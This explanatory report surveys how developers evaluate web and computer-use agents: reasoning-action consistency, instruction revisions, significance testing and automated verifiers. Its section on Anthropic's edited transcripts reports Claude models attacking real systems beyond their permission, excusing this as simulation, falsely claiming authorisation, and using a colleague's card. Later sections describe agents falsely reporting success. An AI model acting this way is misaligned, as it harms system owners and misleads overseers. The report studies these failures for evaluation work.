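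Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, had three models work out the implied action 32 times each and took a majority vote. On 648 hand-picked steps, this method correctly judged whether reasoning and action matched 89.8% of the time. They then applied it to 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B:

| | Steps | Share with the right action |
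|---|---|---|
| Action matched the reasoning | 7,507 | 73.7% |
| Action did not match the reasoning | 2,493 | 18.3% |

A mismatch between the agent's reasoning and its action is therefore a good warning sign, though it may not have caused the error, since a confusing screen could produce both. A developer who looked only for mismatches would miss about half of the errors, because the action matched the reasoning in 1,976 of the 4,013 wrong steps.

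*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found much less disagreement. Its agents, which had to make decisions such as whether to call or raise a bet, almost always did what they had decided. The measured mismatch rate was higher when a program searched the free text for the decision, because the program often picked an option that the agent had only considered. The tasks may also explain part of the difference, since an agent playing cards only has to name its move, while an agent on a screen still has to find the right button. Trouble finding the button can't explain all of it, because the agent performed the wrong kind of action in 61% of the 108 mismatches that Qu and colleagues examined and chose the wrong target in only 37%.

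Developers can train agents to act more consistently with their written reasoning. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses simple rules to penalise contradictions, such as writing that it will type and then clicking. The same rules could flag suspicious steps in a trace. However, *PACT* (2026) warns that a model can also become more consistent by changing its plan to justify a wrong action. For example, an agent asked to get a customer's money back could write "Store credit is fine" and then click "Store credit", which is consistent but fails the task.

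### Swapping the reasoning

Researchers can test whether reasoning affects actions by replacing the reasoning and seeing what the model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, using 396 pairs in which the two decisions had led to different actions. On average, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the action from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the action from the decision that supplied the prompt. But even when 90% of the other decision's reasoning was included, the model's preferred action differed from the one that reasoning had led to in about three cases out of ten.

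*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested small models that had to keep track of whether a file was locked. After the file's status changed, Qwen3-8B, using its own reasoning, moved the file in 37 cases where it was now unlocked and 4 where it was locked. When given reasoning written for the opposite situation, the pattern reversed: it moved the file in 4 cases where it was unlocked and 39 where it was locked.

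Qu and colleagues found a similar influence in phone agents. When they kept the reasoning fixed and had the model choose an action repeatedly, on most steps it chose the same action nearly every time. But written reasoning lowered the share of steps on which GUI-Owl-7B chose the right action, from 67.7% to 64.0% on their own data set. Across the models they analysed, reasoning helped on steps where the model was otherwise unreliable but made it less consistent on steps it usually got right.

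These experiments show that written reasoning often influences the action, but not that the agent wrote down everything that influenced it or that a particular sentence made the difference.

### Anthropic's edited transcripts

Anthropic tested the influence of a model's belief that it was in a simulation in its September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted such statements and reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated.

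The researchers first checked whether the model could recognise the evidence that the systems were real. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the pieces of output from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the run, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described only 1% as real.

They then let the model continue from two points in the transcript, one before it had done anything harmful and one where it was about to commit to a harmful plan. At each point, they first edited the preceding output to look either more real or more simulated. The model continued for five turns, while another Claude model imitated the systems' replies.

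At the later point, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations with the more realistic output, up from about 11% with the less realistic one. Yet it took the harmful actions about 45% of the time with either version. If the model had acted only because it thought the target was simulated, it should have stopped more often when it doubted this.

The belief did change the model's behavior in one case. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It may have treated any doubt that the target was real as permission to continue.

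The model's own recent activity may also have led it to continue. The researchers added a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder.

The same kind of test gave different results for two other models:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
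|---|---|---|
| Unreleased research model | None | Backed off in 5.5% of reruns |
| | Neutral sentence added to its reasoning | Backed off in 14% |
| | Statement added to its reasoning that the setting is simulated | Backed off in 0% |
| | Statement added to its reasoning that the setting is real | Backed off in 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real target in about 69% |
| | Evidence that the target is a real business | Acted on it in about 67% |
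| | Notice from the target that access is not permitted | Acted on it in about 23% |
| | Note from the operator that access is prohibited | Acted on it in 0% |

The research model's written statements about its setting strongly affected its actions. Even a neutral sentence had some effect, so a fair test needs one for comparison. Opus 4.7 had already written that its target was real, and more evidence of this did not change its behavior. It did respond to information about whether it had permission, which it had hardly considered in its reasoning.

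The models' explanations of their own behaviour could not replace these tests. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised to access the system, but when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it said every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when told that the operators wouldn't read them.

Anthropic concluded that Claude's statements alone didn't justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. It doesn't claim that Mythos 5 was lying. It found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and measurements of the model's internal activity were inconclusive. The edited transcripts also have limits. They kept the earlier part of each run, so the model may partly have been continuing what it had already started, and the imitated replies may have differed from real ones.

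Mythos 5 also made such excuses outside cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic found them in about 0.025% of the model's training episodes, mostly in tasks that involved using websites and programs. In one episode, the model had to buy a ticket and used a colleague's credit card, reasoning that this was acceptable in a test environment. The environment was simulated, but a developer who reads such reasoning in a trace shouldn't assume that the agent would behave better on a real website.

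### Missing and summarised reasoning

A trace may not contain all of the model's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out how. A harness can also miss reasoning that the model did write. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, one DeepSeek model returned its reasoning separately from its answer, and less than 1% of the answers contained a conclusion in ordinary text that the researchers could extract. If a harness saved only the answers, this model would appear to act with hardly any explanation.

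Some products show only a summary of the agent's reasoning. If the summary for the kettle return doesn't mention store credit, the agent may have overlooked it, or the summary may have left it out. A summary can also make the reasoning seem to contradict the action when the full text doesn't. Developers should therefore record whether a trace contains the full text or a summary, and be especially careful about drawing conclusions from what is missing.

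### Testing what the agent wrote

Even incomplete reasoning can help a developer decide where to look. For example, the agent wrote that the card was selected, but the next screenshot showed store credit. If the reasoning conflicts with the recorded actions or the changes on the page, the developer should trust those instead.

Checking an agent's explanation of why it did something requires another run. Suppose the agent chooses "No longer needed", the first reason in a menu, and writes that it "seems neutral". On a copy of the shop, the developer can move that reason to the bottom and run the step ten times with each version of the menu. If the agent keeps choosing "No longer needed", its explanation becomes more plausible. If it chooses whatever comes first, instructions about which reasons are neutral would probably not help, and the developer should instead tell the agent to ask the customer.

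## Revising the instructions and testing the revision

An instruction revision changes the written instructions an agent receives without retraining the model. For example, a developer might tell the agent to ask the customer for a reason instead of picking one itself. Some developers call this instruction tuning, but that term usually means a kind of training. Developers often try a revision first because they can write it in minutes and it takes effect on the next run. However, it only helps with some failures, and it can break tasks that the agent used to complete.

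### Which failures better instructions can repair

Instructions can supply information the agent lacks, such as what counts as success, how a particular website works, or when to ask or stop. They can't add a missing command to the harness or make the model click more accurately.

| What went wrong in the kettle return | Likely repair |
|---|---|
| The agent accepts store credit because nobody said where the refund should go | Instructions: state the required result |
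| It can't find the "Return" link, which this shop keeps under "Help" | Instructions: explain how the site works |
| It invents a reason for the return | Instructions: say when to ask the customer |
| The form requires a photo, and the agent can't upload files | Harness: add an upload tool |
| It chooses the right button but keeps clicking beside it | Model, or the way the harness shows the page |
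| It cancels the rest of the order although its instructions forbid this | Permissions: block the action in the harness |
| The shop's "Submit" button is broken that day | None: run the task again later |

Revising an agent's instructions can do harm if the agent did not cause the failure. *GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fails to buy something from an online shop. If the agent overlooked a required option, a reminder to check required fields should help. But if the purchase button was temporarily broken, the developer might add a rule to look for other ways to buy, and the agent would still follow that rule after the button worked again. Such a rule could also encourage the kind of workaround that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026.

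### A vague instruction and its revision

Suppose a company uses an agent to return goods for its customers, with the standing instruction "Process the return the customer asks for and make sure everything is correct." The agent can't tell from this what "correct" means. A revision might read:

> Return only the item the customer names. Send the refund to the card used to pay for the order, not to store credit. If the form requires a reason and the customer hasn't given one, ask. If the page mentions a fee or a change to the rest of the order, stop and ask before submitting. After submitting, open the order history and check the item and the refund method. Report the return as done only if both are right.

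The revision specifies the right result, when the agent should ask, and what evidence it needs before it reports success. It doesn't list buttons to click, so it should still work if the shop rearranges the form. The revision's last two sentences are specific because a general reminder to verify didn't prevent false successes on BreakingWeb.

### Experiments with clearer instructions and feedback

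Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions for 361 OSWorld tasks. For each task, they gave it the original instruction, the starting screen and the script that scores the result. GPT-5 added whatever the script checked but the instruction left out, without turning the instruction into a step-by-step procedure. One task was to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun's Google Scholar entry to a spreadsheet. The clarified version named the file, linked to the right profile, listed the six columns in order and specified which citation figures to use. The success rate on this task rose from 0% to 100%.

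The researchers also tested feedback after a failure, allowing up to five retries. In one version the agent learned only that it had failed, and in the other an AI model playing the user explained what was wrong. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs (pass^3), with the net number of tasks gained in brackets.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
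| Original instruction | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instruction | 57.6% (+48) | 67.3% (+22) | 38.2% (+9) |
| Retries, told only of the failure | 55.7% (+41) | 66.8% (+20) | 49.6% (+50) |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% (+68) | 70.6% (+34) | 63.4% (+100) |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clarified instructions helped about as much as several retries without explanations. Clarified instructions helped Kimi much less. Explanations helped all three models most. In one task, the user wanted Times New Roman as the default font, but GPT-5 changed the font only in the open document. The simulated user then explained that the change should apply to all future documents. In another task, Kimi added a comment to a slide when the user wanted speaker notes. Both initial interpretations were reasonable, so an agent that asked before acting might not have needed a retry.

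A developer should expect smaller gains on a live website, because the retries depended on a scoring script that recognised every failure. Without such a script, a task that the agent wrongly reported as complete would trigger no feedback. A failed attempt may also have submitted something that a retry can't undo.

The clarifications also relied on the scoring scripts, which a developer usually doesn't have for a live site. Even with the scripts, GPT-5's rewrites made 20 tasks impossible and five too easy, and the researchers corrected these by hand. In one task, the user wanted a brighter picture, but the rewritten instruction asked for a darker one. The researchers looked for such errors where success rates had changed substantially, so less obvious ones may remain.

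Some of the improvement also came from adapting the instructions to faulty scripts. One user wanted the addresses of five self-service machines for a Macau visa, but the script accepted only three. When the clarified instruction asked for three, the agent succeeded in all three runs, having failed all three before, but the user would have received fewer addresses than they wanted. A company that writes its own criteria can avoid this problem, because its staff know what a correct refund looks like in their records.

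The researchers then tested whether agents could improve further by learning from earlier runs. A model compared several runs of a task and wrote up to ten things to do, up to ten things to avoid, and a plan. The agent used this advice in its next runs, and the model then refined the plan.

| Share of tasks that succeeded in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
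| Clarified instruction only | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| With a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| With the refined plan | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

GPT-5 improved in both rounds. Claude lost a net 15 reliable tasks in the first round, a statistically significant drop, and the refined plans only brought it back close to where it started. The researchers suspect the plans were incomplete because Claude often works through code, and the model that compared the runs had trouble detecting the resulting changes. They wrote each plan for a single task and tested it on that same task, so the results don't show whether such plans help with new tasks.

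### Turning past runs into reusable guidance

A company's agent has to handle orders that nobody has tested. Several methods therefore try to extract more general guidance from past runs.

*JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) turns traces into short hints. A model first picks out the decisive steps in one or more traces. The method then discards the page contents from all other steps, which shortens the material by 80% to 95%. A second stage writes a hint from what remains and labels it with the situation it applies to. When the agent starts a new task, the system finds hints that match the task's goal. The method can also learn from failed runs alone.

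Many of the hints supply missing knowledge about a website. In a business application, for example, agents kept typing into the wrong search box or clicking before a menu had loaded. The hint was to use a particular menu and wait for it to fill. On a shop's administration pages, agents counted cancelled orders on the first page only, so the hint was to clear the default filters and go through every page.

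With GPT-5 mini, the hints raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.68 on WorkArena-L1, a set of tasks in the business software ServiceNow. Hints that people wrote for 16 difficult cases gave 0.66, and passages from the software's documentation gave 0.64. On WebArena-Lite, which covers several kinds of website, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.34, a gain smaller than the standard error of 0.03. When Nekoei and colleagues used only hints from other tasks, the agents still improved on WorkArena-L1 but not measurably on WebArena-Lite. The hints seem most useful to a company that repeats similar work on one site.

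*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) produces a detailed workflow instead of separate hints. Starting from a task such as a flight search, a model generates variants with other dates, ticket types or websites. The agent attempts each version five times. Failed runs provide checks to make before or after a step, such as confirming that a field shows the right date. Successful runs provide the main steps and fallback actions for when a check fails. The agent can retry a failed step up to three times before the system explains the problem to the user and asks for help.

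Liu and colleagues tested this on 15 families of web tasks with GPT-4o:

| Guidance | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Task description only | 24.2% |
| Record of a successful run | 41.4% |
| General plan from earlier runs | 48.6% |
| Workflow with checks but no fallback actions | 50.1% |
| Full workflow | 70.1% |

The fallback actions appear to account for most of the advantage over a general plan. Without them, the agents often noticed an error and then repeated it. The rates are uncertain because a GPT-4o judge scored the runs, and it agreed with a person on only about 35 of the 45 judgments checked. The researchers also tested the workflows on the same families of tasks they had used to build them.

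People found it hard to write such guidance themselves. In an earlier part of the study, six participants each spent about half an hour diagnosing three failed tasks and correcting the agent's plans. Their corrections raised the success rate by only about 5.4 percentage points. Several were unsure how much detail the agent needed.

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) starts with people's comments on traces. Each comment takes less than five minutes to write. For example, a reviewer might note that the agent never opened the menu for choosing a phone model. A model links each comment to the behaviour it describes and groups similar behaviours into measures, such as whether the agent uses the right page elements. Each measure has a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour, and another model uses the measures to rate new runs.

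On the web benchmarks WebArena and WebVoyager, the best sets of measures covered 88% of the points that people had raised. The method can therefore organise feedback about web agents, but Zhu and colleagues used only text-based games to test whether it improves instructions. In a puzzle game, they collected comments on six tasks and revised the agent's prompt over three rounds. GPT-4o's success rate on the other 34 tasks rose from 33% to 53%. In an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, performance dipped in the last round because the agent began to overthink.

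### Letting a program revise the instructions

Automatic prompt optimisers repeatedly run tasks, read the traces and revise the instructions. The optimiser in *GEPA* (2025) uses a model to analyse runs in ordinary language and keeps a pool of promising versions of the instructions. Yu and colleagues add a second model to select which runs to learn from. It can skip tasks that the agent always passes, failures that the instructions didn't cause, and tasks with inconsistent grades. It can also give the optimiser an earlier successful run of a task that now fails.

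They tested this on 2,640 tasks across four WebArena sites, including a shop and its administration pages. The agent used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, while a stronger model revised its instructions. Each method could use 5,000 runs per site. These are the success rates on tasks that the optimisers hadn't seen, averaged over five runs:

| Instructions | Revised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Revised by Claude Opus 5 |
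|---|---|---|
| Original, written by hand | 72.4% | 73.1% |
| After GEPA | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| After GEPA-Curator | 82.1% | 84.5% |

This is good evidence that revised instructions can help with new tasks on a familiar site. It doesn't show that they work on other sites or with a stronger agent. Also, 5,000 runs may be impractical on a live website, where every run creates a real order or return.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

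To test a revision, the developer should run the old and new instructions several times on the same tasks, from the same starting states, and change nothing else. A task can count as reliable if every run succeeds. McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use, then looks only at the tasks whose status changed. If b tasks became reliable and c stopped being reliable, the test statistic is

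(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the revision had no effect, each changed task would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a revision makes 30 tasks reliable and 12 unreliable. The statistic is 18² / 42, or 7.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If another revision makes nine tasks reliable and five unreliable, the statistic is only 4² / 14, or 1.1. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time. The second revision may still be useful, but the developer needs to test it on more tasks to find out.

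Whether a result passes the threshold depends on the number of changed tasks as well as the net gain. A net gain of nine, like Kimi's with clarified instructions, passes only if no more than 21 tasks changed in total.

McNemar's test ignores partial progress, such as a task that goes from one success in three runs to two. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore also compared the number of successes per task with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. By that measure, clarification did significantly help Kimi. Both tests treat all tasks as equally important, so the developer should still read the list of losses. A revision that fixes 30 product searches and breaks 12 refunds would pass McNemar's test, but a shop should probably reject it.

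### Held-out tasks and regression tests

A developer who keeps revising until the test tasks pass may end up with instructions that work only on those tasks. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) warns that revising an agent after every failed trace often produces brittle changes of this kind. Repeated testing also makes a false positive more likely. If a developer tests 20 useless revisions at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to make a difference.

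The usual protection is to hold back some tasks when writing revisions. Yu and colleagues used three fifths of their tasks to write revisions, one fifth to choose among them and one fifth for the final test. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to rules about when and how an agent asks its user questions. A new version of the rules must beat the old one on the tasks that prompted the revision, then beat the best earlier version on held-out tasks.

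This guarantees that the best version's recorded score on held-out tasks never falls. Ma and colleagues say the version itself never gets worse on those tasks, but a worse version can still be accepted after a lucky set of runs. A developer who has used held-out tasks to choose between many versions therefore needs a fresh set for the final test. The held-out tasks should also differ in the ways that real work will differ. Tasks that differ only in the order number would show little about how the agent handles a gift, a partial refund or a different shop.

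New rules can also conflict with old ones. "Always refund the card that paid" is sensible unless the person returning the item received it as a gift. "Complete returns without interrupting the customer" conflicts with a rule to ask the customer about fees. Yu and colleagues note that tasks the agent had mastered can start to fail when an optimiser adds conflicting rules or shortens the instructions, so their system reconsiders skipped tasks in each round.

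Regression tests, a more general safeguard, rerun tasks that used to work to check that a change hasn't broken them. A developer could start with tasks the agent already completes reliably and add one for every failure a revision repairs. Some tests should require the agent to stop or ask, and others should require it to finish without asking, to catch a cautious new rule that makes it interrupt every routine return.

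These tests are also useful when nobody has changed the instructions. A rule that the "Return" link is under "Help" becomes misleading once the shop moves the link. A new model may also benefit less from the same wording, just as the clarified instructions helped GPT-5 a lot but Kimi less. Liu and colleagues expect better models to need fewer detailed checks and to be able to work from the main steps alone. After changing models, a developer should therefore retest the original short instructions alongside the current ones and remove rules that no longer help.

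## Checking automatically whether a run succeeded

A developer comparing two sets of instructions needs to know which runs succeeded, and so does a company whose agents process returns overnight. People can check a few dozen runs by hand, but not thousands, so many developers use a verifier, a program or model that judges from evidence whether a run achieved its task. A verifier can mistakenly accept a failed run (a false positive) or reject a successful one (a false negative).

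### Three kinds of evidence

To judge the kettle return, a verifier could use the shop's records, the screenshots and actions in the trace, or the agent's closing message.

| Evidence | What it shows | Availability outside a test site |
|---|---|---|
| Backend state | Whether the server stored the return, and with which refund method | Direct access only for the shop; others can reload pages such as the order history |
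| Screenshots and actions | What the page displayed and what the agent did | Every run, if the harness saved them |
| The agent's own account | What the agent believed or reported | Every run, but it may be false |

The website's backend state is the strongest evidence of whether a run succeeded, and access to it is one reason researchers host their own test websites. A shop that uses agents on its own administration pages can also query its database.

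Even a check with access to the stored data can be written incorrectly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases the check had rejected acceptable work, and in the rest the task itself was broken. WebArena's checks, which partly match the wording of answers, had wrongly failed 5 of 23 audited runs. The audit found no errors among 24 verdicts on WorkArena, whose checks read the stored state. That is encouraging, but a check with a 10% error rate would still have about an 8% chance of making no errors in 24 verdicts.

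A harness can also record the browser's network traffic on any website and use it as evidence. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes how WebArena Verified, a corrected version of WebArena, grades some tasks by whether the browser sent a particular request. But the browser can send a request that never reaches the server, as happened with returns on BreakingWeb's altered sites. An agent may also complete the task by another route without sending the expected request.

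### How the Universal Verifier works

For most live websites, a verifier has to work from the trace. Microsoft's Universal Verifier, from April, is a detailed example. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a series of calls to a model, which can be summarised in six steps:

1. The model writes a list of criteria from the task alone, without seeing the run, and gives each a number of points.
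2. It rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion and selects the most relevant few for each one.
3. It notes what those screenshots show and drops any criterion that turned out not to apply.
4. It scores the criteria, first from the agent's actions alone and then with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims.
5. It searches the run for side effects.
6. It decides whether the user got what they wanted, and lists the agent's errors with the steps where they occurred.

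In an early version, the model wrote and scored the criteria in a single step and tended to adapt them to whatever the agent had done. It also invented requirements. When a user asked for a live music event in Nashville and some songs by the performers, the criteria also required ticket information and web links, so a good run got 5 of 9 points and failed. With better criteria, it got 5 of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of their total improvement to better criteria.

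Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion helps with long runs, where the only relevant screenshot may come well before the end. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but an earlier screenshot of the research paper showed 2.8%. A verifier given only the last few screenshots could have missed the discrepancy.

The criteria can't list every unwanted thing an agent might do, so the verifier checks for side effects separately. For example, a user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, but the agent also added the sensor to the cart.

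### Separate scores for process and outcome

The Universal Verifier gives each run two scores. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points possible, counting only the criteria that applied

The outcome score is simply yes or no, depending on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Suppose the kettle return is scored on choosing the kettle (3 points), refunding the card (4) and submitting the form (3). A fourth criterion, asking the customer for a reason (2), counts only if the form requires one. If it doesn't, an agent that returns the kettle for store credit earns 6 of 10 points, a process score of 0.6, and fails on outcome.

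If the shop's website is down and the agent reports this clearly, it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. The customer only cares that the kettle hasn't been returned, but the developer needs to know that rewriting the agent's instructions wouldn't help. Pass rates on process and outcome can differ widely. When Rosset and colleagues applied their verifier to GPT-5's runs on Online-Mind2Web, 64.9% passed on process, with a pass mark of 0.8, but only 48.6% passed on outcome. The benchmark's own judge had passed 62.0%.

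### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues compared three verifiers with human judgments of outcome. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its actions. WebJudge, the automatic judge of Online-Mind2Web, receives the actions and selected screenshots but not the final answer. All the runs came from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft staff labelled 140 of them, and annotators hired through the browser company Browserbase labelled another 106. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

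| Verifier and model | Failures accepted (140 runs) | Successes rejected | Kappa | Failures accepted (106 runs) | Successes rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
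| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepted a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. The older judges became stricter when given the same model, but their agreement with people still fell well short of the Universal Verifier's, so much of its advantage must come from its design.

Both sets of labels favour the verifier somewhat. The researchers used the 140 runs to develop it over 32 experiments, so it may be partly fitted to them. For the 106 runs, the labels are those the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. On the labels they gave beforehand, kappa was only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs that people considered successful.

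The annotators changed 34 of their judgments after seeing the verifier's verdict, 33 of them in its favour. Some changes were real corrections. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, and an annotator passed the run, but a cheaper car was visible in the results. In other cases, the annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. The data don't distinguish corrections from deference, so they only partly support the claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other (the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57 before they saw the verdict).

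### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a run succeeded. Before seeing the verifier's output, pairs of Browserbase annotators agreed on the outcome in 79.6% of tasks and on the process verdict in 72.8%. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged each run independently and were unanimous on 75% of runs.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Rosset and colleagues accept an agent's rounding of $5.95 to $6, because most users would. Sun, Cheng and colleagues fail an agent that gives a correct answer from memory without checking it on the website, even though a user might be happy with the answer. A verifier that follows one rule will score lower on data labelled by the other. A Microsoft annotator reviewed 30 runs labelled successful in AgentRewardBench, an older dataset of web runs, and found that 8 didn't meet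 the team's own standard.

A company can avoid much of the disagreement about whether a run succeeded by defining success in terms of its records. Two people who disagree about whether an agent handled a return well will probably still agree on whether the database lists a returned kettle and a card refund.

### Judges that believe the agent

OSReward, from July, tests models that judge whether an agent's run succeeded. It includes 1,019 runs on websites, Windows, Linux and Android, and 43% of the runs succeeded. Sun, Cheng and colleagues gave 27 models the agent's written reasoning and actions from the whole run, along with the last five screenshots.

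Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 89.7% of its verdicts correct. On a harder subset of 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, and the average model scored 52%. Since 70% of the hard runs were failures, a program that always answered "fail" would have matched the best model's accuracy. But it would have rejected every success, whereas Opus 4.8 recognised about 70% of both the successes and the failures.

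The models were about three times as likely to accept a failure as to reject a success, and the ratio was about two to one for the strongest. Accepting an unfinished task made up two thirds of all errors and was every model's most common mistake. In one run, the agent reported running a command that the task required. The command appeared nowhere in the terminal, but judges accepted the run.

To find out what the verdicts depended on, the researchers changed what the models saw:

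| Change | Drop in accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different selection of the final screenshots | Under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Agent's reasoning removed, actions kept | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Reasoning and actions both removed | 7.2 points | 22.7% |

Running the same model again on the same material, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts, so the choice of screenshots had no more effect than this random variation. The researchers conclude that the judges rely more on the agent's narrative than on the screen. But some reliance on the text was unavoidable, because it covered the entire run while the screenshots covered only its end. The list of actions also seems to have contributed more than the agent's reasoning. Screenshots were still useful in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, where removing them altogether changed 12 verdicts by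 one AI judge and 13 by another, and both then missed more of the benchmarks' errors.

Judges also have particular trouble with side effects. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, recorded people doing desktop tasks and paired some recordings with a slightly different instruction, so that the work looked complete but no longer matched the request. The best judge, GPT-5.5 working through the programming tool Codex, averaged 80.9% accuracy across matching and non-matching pairs in the main test. The main judges identified side effects less often than any other type of failure. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which a status update went to a channel for all staff, which the instruction didn't call for.

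### Gathering further evidence

A judge that only reads the trace can't settle questions that the trace leaves open. In October, researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong introduced *VeriCUA*, whose verifier can inspect the system after the agent has finished (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The verifier explores the application before writing its requirements, then checks each one by reading files, databases, settings or the screen. Every finding must cite a check that the verifier ran. The agent's closing message can suggest where to look but can't count as proof. If the evidence doesn't settle a requirement, the verifier can decline to give a verdict.

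The researchers compared it with a model that saw only the final screenshot and with a checking program that a model wrote for each task. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash. In the table, a declined verdict counts as a rejection.

| Test | Failures accepted: screenshot judge | Failures accepted: generated program | Failures accepted: VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Correct when it decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
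| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

In one phone task, the user wanted one video, but the agent recorded three clips. Both of the other methods passed the run, while VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media records. VeriCUA's error rate on OSWorld may be lower than the table shows. It accepted 28 runs that the official checker had failed, but the checker was wrong about roughly 18 of them. Without those runs, the rate would be about 5%.

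None of these live tests focuses on websites, although OSWorld includes some browser tasks. The WebArena test used only recordings, and VeriCUA had a small advantage, agreeing with the official checks on 82.7% of runs, compared with 81.3% for the next-best method. In 23% of the recordings, the evidence was inconclusive and the verifier fell back on a quick initial judgment.

This thoroughness also takes more tokens (the units of text that model developers charge for) and more time. On phone tasks, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated program. On recorded web runs, it used 150,000 to 208,000 tokens, several times as many as three simpler judges combined. Judging all of OSReward with Claude Opus 4.8 cost between $86 and $100, or up to ten cents a run. At that price, judging millions of runs to train a model would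 be expensive, but a shop could afford it to avoid a wrong refund.

In a separate method also called *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used desktop tasks to train a small model to decide what to check and when to stop. The model agreed with the official checks on 82% of desktop runs but only 62.75% of 100 difficult web runs. GPT-5.4 in the same set-up agreed on 58.5% of the web runs. The researchers also warn that inspecting a system can change it. Google's verifier avoids this by using read-only tools, but live websites have no equivalent. Even opening an email may mark it as read, so a verifier that clicks through a customer's account could cause side effects.

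### Shared blind spots

If the agent mistakes "Store credit" for the customer's card, a verifier built on the same model may make the same mistake. Using a model from another company may not help much. Among the judges in OSReward, agreement (kappa) averaged 0.731 between models from the same family and 0.709 between families. If two judges were each right on 89% of runs and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1% of runs, but a kappa of 0.71 implies roughly 4%. A majority vote of the top three judges was only about a point more accurate than the best one alone. At least one of the judges was right on 99% of runs, but voting doesn't reliably identify which one.

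These figures compare judges with each other, not with the agents they judge. The Google study is more relevant because its agents and verifier used the same model in the live tests. The verifier still rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success, presumably because it looked at evidence the agents hadn't checked. The study didn't test a verifier from another model family on the same runs, so it doesn't show how many of the other 20% the verifier missed because it shared the agents' blind spots. For the kettle return, reading the refund method from the shop's records would probably help more than asking another model to look at the same screenshot.

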